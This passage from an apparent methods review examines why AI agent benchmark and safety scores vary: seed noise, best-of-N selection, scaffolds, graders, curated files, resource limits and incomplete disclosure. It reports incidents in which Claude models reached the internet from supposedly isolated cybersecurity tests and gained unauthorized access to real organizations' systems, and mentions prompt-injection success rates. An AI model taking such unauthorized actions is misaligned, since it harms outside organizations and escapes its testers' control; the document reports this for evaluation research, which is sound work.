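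At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team needs about nine runs per agent to reliably detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Detecting a 5-point improvement takes only two runs. Someone who ran the same agent ten times and reported the best score would gain about 2.3 points on average, as much as many papers claim for a new method.

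Those calculations also assume normally distributed scores, which is easier to defend. Eleven of the twelve combinations passed a normality test. Ten runs are too few for a demanding test, but adding up scores from 500 separate tasks tends to produce a roughly normal total.

How much scores vary between runs depends on the setup. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a GPT-4 agent on a related benchmark, with scores between 17.3% and 18.7% and a standard deviation of 0.49 points. The average was stable, but results on individual tasks varied widely, since the agent solved 32.7% of them at least once in six attempts. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three runs of one agent on the same task scored between 0 and 0.679, although all three began from the same state.

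These benchmarks measure ability, but the same randomness affects safety tests, which often have fewer tasks. If tasks vary independently and as much as on SWE-bench Verified, the score from a single run of 27 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The higher of Grok 4's two AgentDojo scores came from 27 tasks. Noise of that size couldn't explain the gap between the two scores, but it could easily change the order of two models with similar scores.

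Repeated runs also give researchers a choice of what to report. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. Researchers testing prompt injection can similarly report either the share of single attacks that succeed or the share of tasks on which at least one of five attacks succeeds. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, and it is never lower than the first.

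### Choice of checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a policy saved during training. A paper can report the score of the last checkpoint or the best one, and the two scores may differ greatly. When Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on Hopper, one implementation had an average return of 2,021 and a maximum of 3,229. Another had an average of 2,965 and a maximum of 3,034. Comparing the first implementation's maximum with the second's average would make the first look better, despite its lower average.

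Agarwal and colleagues found a similar mismatch on the 26 Atari games. The published scores for an algorithm called CURL were the best of ten evaluations during training. When the researchers used the same method to score DER, the older baseline that CURL was supposed to beat, DER did far better than CURL's published results.

The published results for another algorithm, SUNRISE, used the best of eight hyperparameter configurations for each game, with three runs of each. To measure the effect of this selection alone, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a hyperparameter that did nothing and picked the best of eight results for each game. This selection explained much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over DER. The test is the closest real equivalent of the invented example, because DER's eight configurations were identical and their results differed only by chance.

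Agarwal and colleagues argue that when researchers report the best of N training runs, the method being tested is the whole procedure of training N times and choosing, so researchers should repeat that procedure and average the results. They are replying to a defense people sometimes give for reporting the best run, which is that a user would also train several times and keep the best policy.

The defense is stronger when the claim concerns one policy. Suppose a company trains ten robots, picks the one with the lowest safety cost and tests it again on new episodes in case the first result was luck. If it passes, the company can fairly claim that this robot meets the limit, but not that the training method does. The other nine robots may have caused damage while learning.

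### Discarded runs

Discarding a run is reasonable if a server crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the training itself broke down, the failure is part of the method's performance. Even with 20 seeds, Tomilin and colleagues still had wide intervals on their hardest tasks, which they attribute to agents that occasionally fail to learn a useful policy. Leaving those runs out would have made the methods look more reliable than they are. In the invented example, dropping only the worst of five seeds would lower the expected cost from 27 to 25.5.

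The distinction is harder to make for language-model agents. A score of 0 like the one in *SaaS-Bench* could easily be mistaken for a technical fault, especially when other runs of the same agent went well. In a safety test, an agent that stops halfway may have done nothing harmful yet. Counting that run as safe gives a lower harm rate than excluding it. Either rule is defensible if the team chooses it before seeing which one gives the better score.

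### Telling noise from selection

A lucky result and a selected result can look identical in print. In the invented example, a team that tests one configuration with three seeds and happens to pass would report an average cost of about 23, and so would a team that tries five and keeps the best. Repeating either experiment with new seeds would give an average of about 27. A failed repeat is therefore evidence that the first result was lucky, but not that anyone selected it.

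Repeating many studies is more informative than repeating one. If teams published every result, reruns would do better than the originals about as often as they did worse. Consistently worse reruns are a sign of selection somewhere, although the cause could be journals that prefer successes rather than researchers who drop runs.

Another possible sign is a cluster of results just inside the pass mark. Bell and Kampman cite a study that found unexpectedly many psychology results just below the 5% threshold for significance. A cluster of costs near the limit of 25 would be weaker evidence, because Lagrangian methods are designed to bring costs close to the limit. Many costs of 24.9 and hardly any of 25.1 would be more suspicious. Tomilin and colleagues published costs of 25.1 and 25.3 and counted both as failures, which is a small point in their favor.

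The most direct evidence would be a complete log that automatically records each run's settings and seed when it starts, and its outcome when it ends. A list of seeds is not enough, since the same seed can give different results. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because graphics processors don't perform every calculation in exactly the same order. An outsider therefore can't always check a run by repeating its seed, and a researcher could rerun one seed until it gave a good result.

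Simmons and colleagues proposed a less demanding remedy. Researchers would fix their stopping rule in advance and report it, list every measure and condition, and give the results both with and without any data they excluded. For agents, researchers would state the planned number of runs, list every configuration they tried and report the average with the discarded runs included. Simmons and colleagues concede that their rules can't reveal experiments that nobody reported and won't stop someone who is willing to lie. But if a researcher states "we ran only these five seeds", others could later use a log to show that the claim is false.

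The cases from Atari and robot control show that selective reporting happens in reinforcement learning, but not how common it is, because critics chose which papers to examine. Bell and Kampman suggest surveying machine learning researchers, and cite a similar survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting.

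## Scaffold, question format and grading in agent safety tests

Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score can vary by a few points between identical runs. The scaffold, question format and grader that testers choose can each change a language-model agent's safety score by more than chance does. Gringras (2026) measured all three effects in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

### Six models, four benchmarks, four setups

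Gringras tested six models in the versions available in February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The 2,617 questions came from four safety benchmarks:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. Each question is about a short passage. Half of the passages don't contain the answer, so the correct choice is some form of "unknown".
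- TruthfulQA (817) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy test (500) asks for an opinion after the user has made their own view clear. An answer counts as safe if it resists the pressure to agree.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together) mix 375 harmless requests that a model should answer with 125 harmful ones that it should refuse.

Each model answered the questions through a direct call, with only a standard system prompt, and through three scaffolds:

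- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and the models used one in about a quarter of the runs.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model acts as a critic. It checks the answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers them separately and combines the results.

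This gave 62,808 responses. Gringras analyzed 60,112 of them and excluded the other 2,696, mostly because an older version of Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions. The sycophancy results therefore cover only five models.

### What the averages hide

The table shows how each scaffold changed the share of safe answers compared with a direct call, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
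|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Overall, map-reduce lowered the safe share from 75.9% to 68.6%, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Gringras had decided in advance to treat a scaffold as equivalent to a direct call if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lay within 2 percentage points of zero. The other two scaffolds met this test, with intervals of −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the multi-agent scaffold. Both effects were also statistically significant, because the study was large enough to detect differences too small to matter.

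The multi-agent average is close to zero only because a loss on BBQ and a gain on TruthfulQA cancel out. The critic seems to have made models too cautious on BBQ. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the rest. A tester who used only the questions whose passage lacked the answer would have reported that the critic makes models slightly less biased.

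Map-reduce's gain on XSTest and OR-Bench is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement, but Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful requests fell too, from 94.4% to 83.2%. The combined benchmark has three harmless requests for every harmful one, so a scaffold that made a model 10 percentage points more likely to answer any request would raise its score by 5 points.

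Across the study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The 0.5% averages over effects that differ in size and direction, so the scaffold can still matter in individual cases. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst setups were 47.5 points apart.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are multiple choice. In map-reduce, a question passes through three stages:

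1. The model receives the full question, including the answer options, with an instruction to break it into smaller questions.
2. Separate calls to the same model, known as workers, answer the smaller questions. Each worker sees the benchmark's general instructions and its own small question, but not the original.
3. A final call, the reducer, receives the workers' answers along with the original question and its options, and picks an option.

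The answer options usually disappear between the first two stages because the model doesn't copy them into the smaller questions. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs and found markers of answer options in 75 of the opening prompts but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts.

Suppose a passage says that Robert and Margaret both asked about a new phone, and a question asks which of them is bad with technology. The options are "Robert", "Margaret" and "not answerable". A worker that sees only "Who is bad with technology?" isn't reminded that the question may have no answer, so it may reply with a name. The reducer can still choose "not answerable", but it then has to reject the worker's confident answer.

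To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. Five models answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
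| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options therefore explain much of the loss for four of the models, but none of it for Llama 4. These estimates are rough because the note also changed the workers' instructions. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause the loss. In another test, asking models to reason step by step with the options in view changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points on the same questions.

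A small comparison suggests that other programs called "map-reduce" may behave quite differently. The version in LangChain, a popular library for building agents, passes the original question to its workers. DeepSeek's score on 50 BBQ questions fell 4 points with this version and 28 points with the version in the main study. The 7.3-point drop therefore applies to one implementation. It is also weak evidence of how a deployed agent would treat its users, who rarely ask multiple-choice questions.

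### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

If removing the options can change a score this much, question format may matter even without a scaffold. Gringras wrote 220 questions in two forms, with and without answer options, and gave them to five models. The table leaves out ten factual control questions. Changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change |
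|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Without answer options, models looked safer on all three safety tests and less knowledgeable on MMLU. The format also changed which model looked best on the sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in the open-ended version. On BBQ, the differences between models nearly disappeared in the open-ended format, where all of them scored at least 97.5%.

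These gaps don't show how much the models' behavior changed, because the grader changed too. A program read the letter of each multiple-choice answer, while a language model judged the open-ended ones and may have been more lenient. In one of Gringras's checks for leniency, a language model reviewed 30 of the open-ended BBQ verdicts and found none that were too generous. On the ten control questions, the open-ended score was 1 point lower, but with so few questions the confidence interval ran from −16 to +15, too wide to rule out a large bias. Having people grade a sample without knowing the judge's verdicts would be a better check.

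Vague answers are a less likely explanation for the BBQ gap. A model can score well on half of BBQ by saying it can't tell, but most of the gap came from questions with a definite answer, where accuracy rose from 91.1% to 99.3%.

### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score, but it changed individual models' scores a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of independent answers fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% with direct calls to 32.2% with map-reduce. On the same questions, Llama 4's rate rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. A study that tested only one of these models could therefore recommend map-reduce as a treatment for sycophancy or warn against it, depending on the model.

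The difference may come from what the models put in the smaller questions. The original questions include details about the user, such as political leaning. When a model repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in a smaller question, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Opus repeated such details in half of its runs and Llama 4 in a quarter. Gringras thought of this explanation after seeing the data, and it doesn't fit every model. DeepSeek repeated the details most often, in 58.0% of runs, but its score fell by only 4.2 points.

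The wording of a scaffold's prompts can affect results more than its structure. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied how insistently the instructions told the model to check for bias. The strongest wording lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. The weakest wording changed it by less than 4 points in either direction. On TruthfulQA, the strongest instruction to check for misconceptions raised every model's score, by up to 18.7 points. A report that names the scaffold but not its prompts therefore omits information that can change the result.

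### What a keyword grader would have found

XSTest and OR-Bench need a grader that can detect refusals. A simple grader searches each response for typical refusal phrases. But an agent in a scaffold tends to write at length, and a keyword grader can wrongly label a refusal as partial compliance when the refusal discusses the request.

An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a keyword grader, although its preregistration (the plan filed before data collection) specified a language-model judge. The current version uses the judge, reports that the earlier version departed from the plan, and compares the two graders on five exploratory findings.

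| Finding | Keyword grader | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in unnecessary refusals with map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Share of sub-calls that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Differences in how models' safety behavior is organized | three distinct types | distinct only on clear-cut requests |

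Only the first finding would have been about the same. The keyword grader would have created, reversed or overstated the other four. Any of those four could have supported a paper claiming that scaffolds weaken safety, even though the raw data would have been genuine.

The two graders agreed poorly over the benchmark's 11,622 responses, with a kappa of 0.35. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed much better with Claude Opus 4.6, with a kappa of 0.86. That supports Gemini's grades but doesn't prove them right, since two language models can share a bias. In a sample of 50 responses, GPT-5.2 agreed with Gemini less well, with a kappa of only 0.49.

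### Reading a multiple-choice answer

Even multiple-choice grading requires a rule for finding the answer letter in a response. Llama 4's responses often discuss several options before the final answer, so Gringras counted the last letter in each response as the answer. This rule raised Llama 4's BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0% and hardly affected the other models.

Some responses contain no readable answer. The main analysis counted these as unsafe, which is reasonable for a deployed system that has to produce an answer, but leaving them out is also reasonable. On the multiple-choice tests, Opus lost 14.7 points with map-reduce when these responses counted as unsafe and 10.7 when they were left out. Gemini's result with ReAct went from −1.6 to +0.6.

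A scoring bug had a larger effect in a side test of commercial agent frameworks. The program that read the answers accepted any single capital letter, so it counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as a choice. This made two frameworks appear 48 points apart on a test of factual knowledge, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15. In another case, a program left the options out of the BBQ questions, so no model ever chose "unknown", which looked like strong evidence that the frameworks made models biased. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and responses.

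Such corrections can be one-sided if testers look for errors only after a bad score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 150 runs that five capability benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the grader had marked a completed task as failed, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One benchmark, WorkArena, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, so such errors are avoidable.

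Dong and colleagues checked only failures, so they couldn't find undeserved passes, and correcting the errors they found could only raise the agents' scores. Similarly, a developer who rechecks only the responses marked unsafe in a safety test would lower the measured harm rate, even if every correction were right.

### The specification curve

Gringras also drew a specification curve, a plot of the results under many combinations of analytic choices, in order of size. It varies three choices:

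- which benchmarks to include (all four, all but sycophancy, or all but XSTest and OR-Bench);
- which models to include (all six, all but Opus, or all but DeepSeek);
- whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or leave them out.

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. For each one, Gringras calculated an odds ratio, the odds of a safe answer with the scaffold divided by the odds with a direct call. A ratio below 1 means the scaffold made safe answers less likely. For map-reduce, the ratio ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 and was statistically significant in all 18 specifications, so none of these choices can account for the result.

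A broader specification curve varied nine analysis choices across 384 specifications, using five of the models. Map-reduce appeared in 256 specifications, and in 249 of those its ratio was below 1. Results for the multi-agent scaffold were less consistent. It slightly reduced safety in the main analysis but significantly improved it in 74.2% of the broader curve's specifications. A researcher could therefore have published either conclusion about this scaffold by choosing a different defensible analysis.

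Even the broader curve covers only some of the possible choices. The preregistration listed 29 choices and included a plan for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications. A specification curve also can't reveal an error that every specification shares, so it didn't expose the program that read "I" as an answer.

### Limits of the study

The four benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, which Gringras calls proxy properties. Gringras did not test for deception, dangerous knowledge or harmful actions. The models mostly answered questions in text and had no inbox or bank account to misuse, so the study is stronger evidence about safety scores than about what an agent would do with real tools. The scaffolds were also simple, and no company had tuned them for its product.

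One person designed the study and interpreted its results, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, helped build the software that ran it. The prompts or the rules for reading answers might therefore suit Opus better than the other models. When Opus is excluded, the map-reduce effect shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points but remains highly significant, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. Gringras published the code and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model.

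### Scaffolds and rankings in capability tests

The remaining studies of scaffolds, files and computing resources measured how well agents complete tasks. They are evidence that these settings can change an agent's results, but not that these settings change how safely it behaves.

The scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding* mostly changed how a question was asked, but in a capability test a scaffold can do part of the agent's job. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined ComtradeBench, where an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

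The grader checked the form of a submission and the agent's own account of the work, but never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct records, and an empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

The team then made the models do the work themselves and graded them against the true records. Scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two smaller models. Neither change was enough by itself, because the new grader still gave every model the same score when the scaffold did the work, and the old grader missed real failures when the models did it. A preregistered stress test of the agents gave the predicted result with the old grader but showed no effect when the team scored the same runs against the true records.

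Zhang, Motaali and colleagues compared the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that already graded outcomes. Switching scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on a 0-to-1 scale and changed the models' ranking.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how often this happens, using 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They calculated the reliability of each benchmark's ranking, which is close to 1 if the ranking would hold up under new tasks and scaffolds and close to 0 if it would not. For t tasks and s scaffolds, the formula is:

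reliability = M / (M + A/t + B/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variation due to lasting differences between models. A measures how much a model's advantage depends on the task, B measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and E is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with A and E but doesn't change B/s, where s is the number of scaffolds. If M and B are equal, a benchmark with one scaffold can't get above 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four scaffolds, the limit is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

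The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark, while the reliability of rankings of specific model-scaffold pairs ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which complete system to use even when it is a poor guide to which model is better. Adding more similar tasks, even without limit, would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. These estimates are somewhat uncertain because nine of the benchmarks had data from only two or three scaffolds each.

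Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent program, because the program can affect performance. It adds that some of these programs adjust how hard the model reasons in ways that an outside tester can't control or see.

### Who chooses the files

An agent's environment includes the material it can search. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records, with all identifying details changed. Two industry experts turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier. Each expert also picked the files an agent would need for each task, as makers of workplace benchmarks usually do.

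Three agents did every task both with the files the experts had selected and with every file the employee could see, for a total of 192 runs. The experts' selections had a median of nine files, while some employees could see 775. The agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with all of them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 1.0 to 15.6 points, because there were only eight tasks.

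The selections helped mainly by making the evidence easier to find. Agents read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the criteria when given the selected files and 72.8% when given all the files. Once they had read it, they met a similar share of the criteria in both conditions, 82.7% with the selected files and 84.2% with all the files. On one task, however, agents did 13.0 points worse with the selected files.

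Swapping one expert's files for the other's changed a task's score by 6.6 points on average. The three agents kept the same overall order, but Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 shrank from 14.2 points with all the files to 7.7 with the selected ones.

Curated files could plausibly make an agent look safer, though Hua and Lian didn't measure harm. Agents opened about 15 files or records per run when given the experts' selections and 29 when given everything. If some of the company's files had contained confidential data or hidden instructions from an attacker, the agents with less to read would have had fewer chances to mishandle them.

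### Memory and processor limits

Agents that write and run code also depend on the computer they work on. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

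Terminal-Bench's published specification recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system and the official leaderboard's system both followed it. Anthropic's system guaranteed the recommended amount but stopped the agent's container, the sealed-off environment it runs in, as soon as the container exceeded that amount. The leaderboard's system allowed brief use above it.

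Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources prevented crashes but didn't clearly raise the score, because most agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the agents were solving tasks they couldn't solve before.

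On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of software packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models write the calculation from scratch and succeed. A memory limit can therefore favor some models over others because of how they approach a task.

The effect of extra memory depends on the benchmark. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

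Terminal-Bench's maintainers revised 28 tasks in May 2026, and scores rose most on tasks where earlier failures had come from mismatched resources, outdated software or unclear instructions. For version 4.0, they adopted Anthropic's method of finding limits that don't affect the score. They also introduced a version numbering system that safety benchmarks could use. A change in the first number means that testers must run the agents again, a change in the second means that they only need to regrade the old runs, and a change in the third means that old scores remain valid.

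### Simulations that were connected to the internet

Testers sometimes don't know what environment they are using, although all of these experiments assume that they do. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The environment belonged to Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests for Anthropic.

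In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Because its first search had missed this case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff so that METR can run its own investigation.

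An honest report on these tests written before July would have wrongly described the environment as isolated, and readers could not have known. A disclosure rule can't fix this kind of error, because it only makes testers report what they believe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions online in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, but there the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

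Testers can check an environment before they rely on it. Hua and Lian rebuilt their simulated company three times to confirm that every file matched, then planted four faults, including a personal file that the agent shouldn't have been able to open. Their checks caught all four. A cybersecurity team could try to reach the internet from inside its simulation before each batch of tests.

### Which way each change moves a safety score

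Only some of these changes have a known direction.

| Change | Effect on measured safety |
|---|---|
| Open-ended questions instead of multiple choice | higher on average on BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy, though the grader also changed |
| Stronger instructions to check for misconceptions | higher on TruthfulQA in all six models |
| Stronger instructions to check for bias | lower on BBQ in all six models |
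| Map-reduce without the answer options | lower on average on BBQ and TruthfulQA, higher on XSTest and OR-Bench, either way on sycophancy |
| Counting unreadable answers as unsafe | never higher than leaving them out, though a comparison between scaffolds can go either way |
| Adding a critic | either way, depending on the benchmark and the analysis |
| Keyword grader instead of a language-model judge | either way, depending on the finding |
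| Files selected by experts, or more memory | not measured; both raised average scores in capability tests |
| Accidental internet access | not measured |

A reader who learns that a test used map-reduce or a keyword grader can't correct the score by adding a fixed number of points, because the same change raises one model's score and lowers another's. Measuring the effect on a particular model requires running it again with the other setting.

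Changes that raise capability scores could move a safety score in either direction. More memory might let an agent finish a harmful task that would otherwise have crashed, or let a careful agent finish a safety check.

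## What papers and system cards leave out

Rerunning a test requires knowing how the testers set it up, and papers and developers' reports often don't say.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two reports that named the same model but gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon with the reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which score to cite. They then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight of which introduce agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and WebArena. The other four introduce static benchmarks, in which a model only answers questions or writes short programs.

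The auditor scored each paper on five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. A paper's overall score is its average across the fields that apply to it.

| Field | What a paper should state | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | version, tasks used, grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | scaffold, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment image | 0.44 | not applicable |
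| Inference settings | model, sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | tokens, time or money spent | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | how many failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The table shows that the harness field raises the agent average, though Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the field lowers it. Without that field, the agent papers would average 0.36. Most of the gap comes from cost and benchmark identity.

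None of the eight agent papers fully pinned its environment image, the packaged copy of the software and files that the agent works in. Several gave a tag, a name such as "latest" that the maintainers can later attach to a different image. Someone who uses the tag a year later may get a different environment without knowing it. A digest, which is a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents, would identify the original image.

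A single auditor scored all the papers in one pass, and some of the scores are debatable. SWE-bench got 0.5 for inference settings because its paper doesn't name the software that ran its open model, but AgentBench got 1 despite the same omission. The auditor scored OSWorld and MLE-bench from only their abstracts and code repositories because the web versions of the papers failed to load, so some details marked as absent may be in the papers. These problems hardly affect the average, which would be 0.40 without OSWorld and MLE-bench.

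The sample is a bigger limitation. All twelve benchmarks measure capability, and the audit covered only the papers that introduced them, not the many later papers that report scores on them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements about how the tests were run, and every 0 in the audit was for an omission.

### Silent subsetting, harness drift and grader opacity

Silent subsetting means running part of a benchmark and reporting the result as if it covered the whole. Teams usually do this to save money, since running an agent on all 812 WebArena tasks can cost thousands of dollars. Suppose an agent can solve 244 of them, or 30%. If a team skips 300 long tasks that the agent would have failed, the agent's reported score rises to 244 out of 512, or 48%. Running fewer tasks for this reason is reasonable, but readers need to know which ones the team skipped.

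Harness drift occurs when researchers use different agent programs, or scaffolds, under the same benchmark name and don't identify them precisely. For example, one of the two conflicting SWE-bench Verified reports used the benchmark's official scaffold, and the other used a custom one. The official scaffold's version tag had also changed in the meantime, so even "the official scaffold" no longer identified a single program.

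Grader opacity means describing a grader without saying exactly which version produced the scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, shows how much the choice of grader can affect scores. On MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a long conversation, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the default grader, GPT-4o, and 46.2% with o3-mini as the grader. The ranking also changed, with o3-mini trailing GPT-4.5 by 3.9 points under the default grader but leading by 0.1 when it graded its own answers.

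OpenAI published both sets of scores and explained that o3-mini had graded more accurately on the samples OpenAI inspected. If it had published only the o3-mini scores, readers would probably have compared 46.2% with leaderboard scores from the other grader.

In a footnote on the same page, OpenAI explains how it graded GPQA, a test of advanced science knowledge. It used a language model to find the final answer in each response, and says this raises GPT-4o's score from about 46% to 54%. The table still lists GPT-4o at 46.0%, which looks like the score from the older method. If so, using the same grader for both models would shrink GPT-4.1's lead from 20 points to about 12, which readers can notice only because OpenAI included the footnote.

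### Twenty-three missing problems

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because the solutions to the other 23 couldn't run on its infrastructure. It disclosed this, listed the 23 problems and reported two scores, 54.6% on the problems it ran and 52.1% with the missing ones counted as failures.

That is enough to work out how much the omission could change the score. GPT-4.1 solved about 260 of the 477 problems. If it had failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the full benchmark would be 260/500, or about 52%. If it had solved them all, the score would be 283/500, or about 57%. Without the disclosure, a reader would see only 54.6% and have no reason to consider a range.

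Naming the excluded problems lets others check whether they were unusually hard. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a similar check on the 16 problems Epoch leaves out of its own tests. At least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16, and leaving out all 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Epoch adds that OpenAI also used 477 problems for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. Counting Epoch's own 484, at least four sets of problems have gone by the same name. The differences are probably small, but they could change the order of two models a point or two apart. OpenAI has since abandoned the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning its problems have leaked into training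 data.

### Before and after safeguards

A safety report can also leave out which version of a model the developer tested. Developers add safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Testing the model before adding them shows how much harm it could help with if someone got around the safeguards or stole the model, while testing it afterward shows whether the safeguards work. Without knowing which version was tested, readers can't tell whether a low score on dangerous knowledge means the model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer.

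Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, compared four models in this way for the research group FAR.AI. They measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger the safeguards, then rewrote the questions as requests someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
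|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

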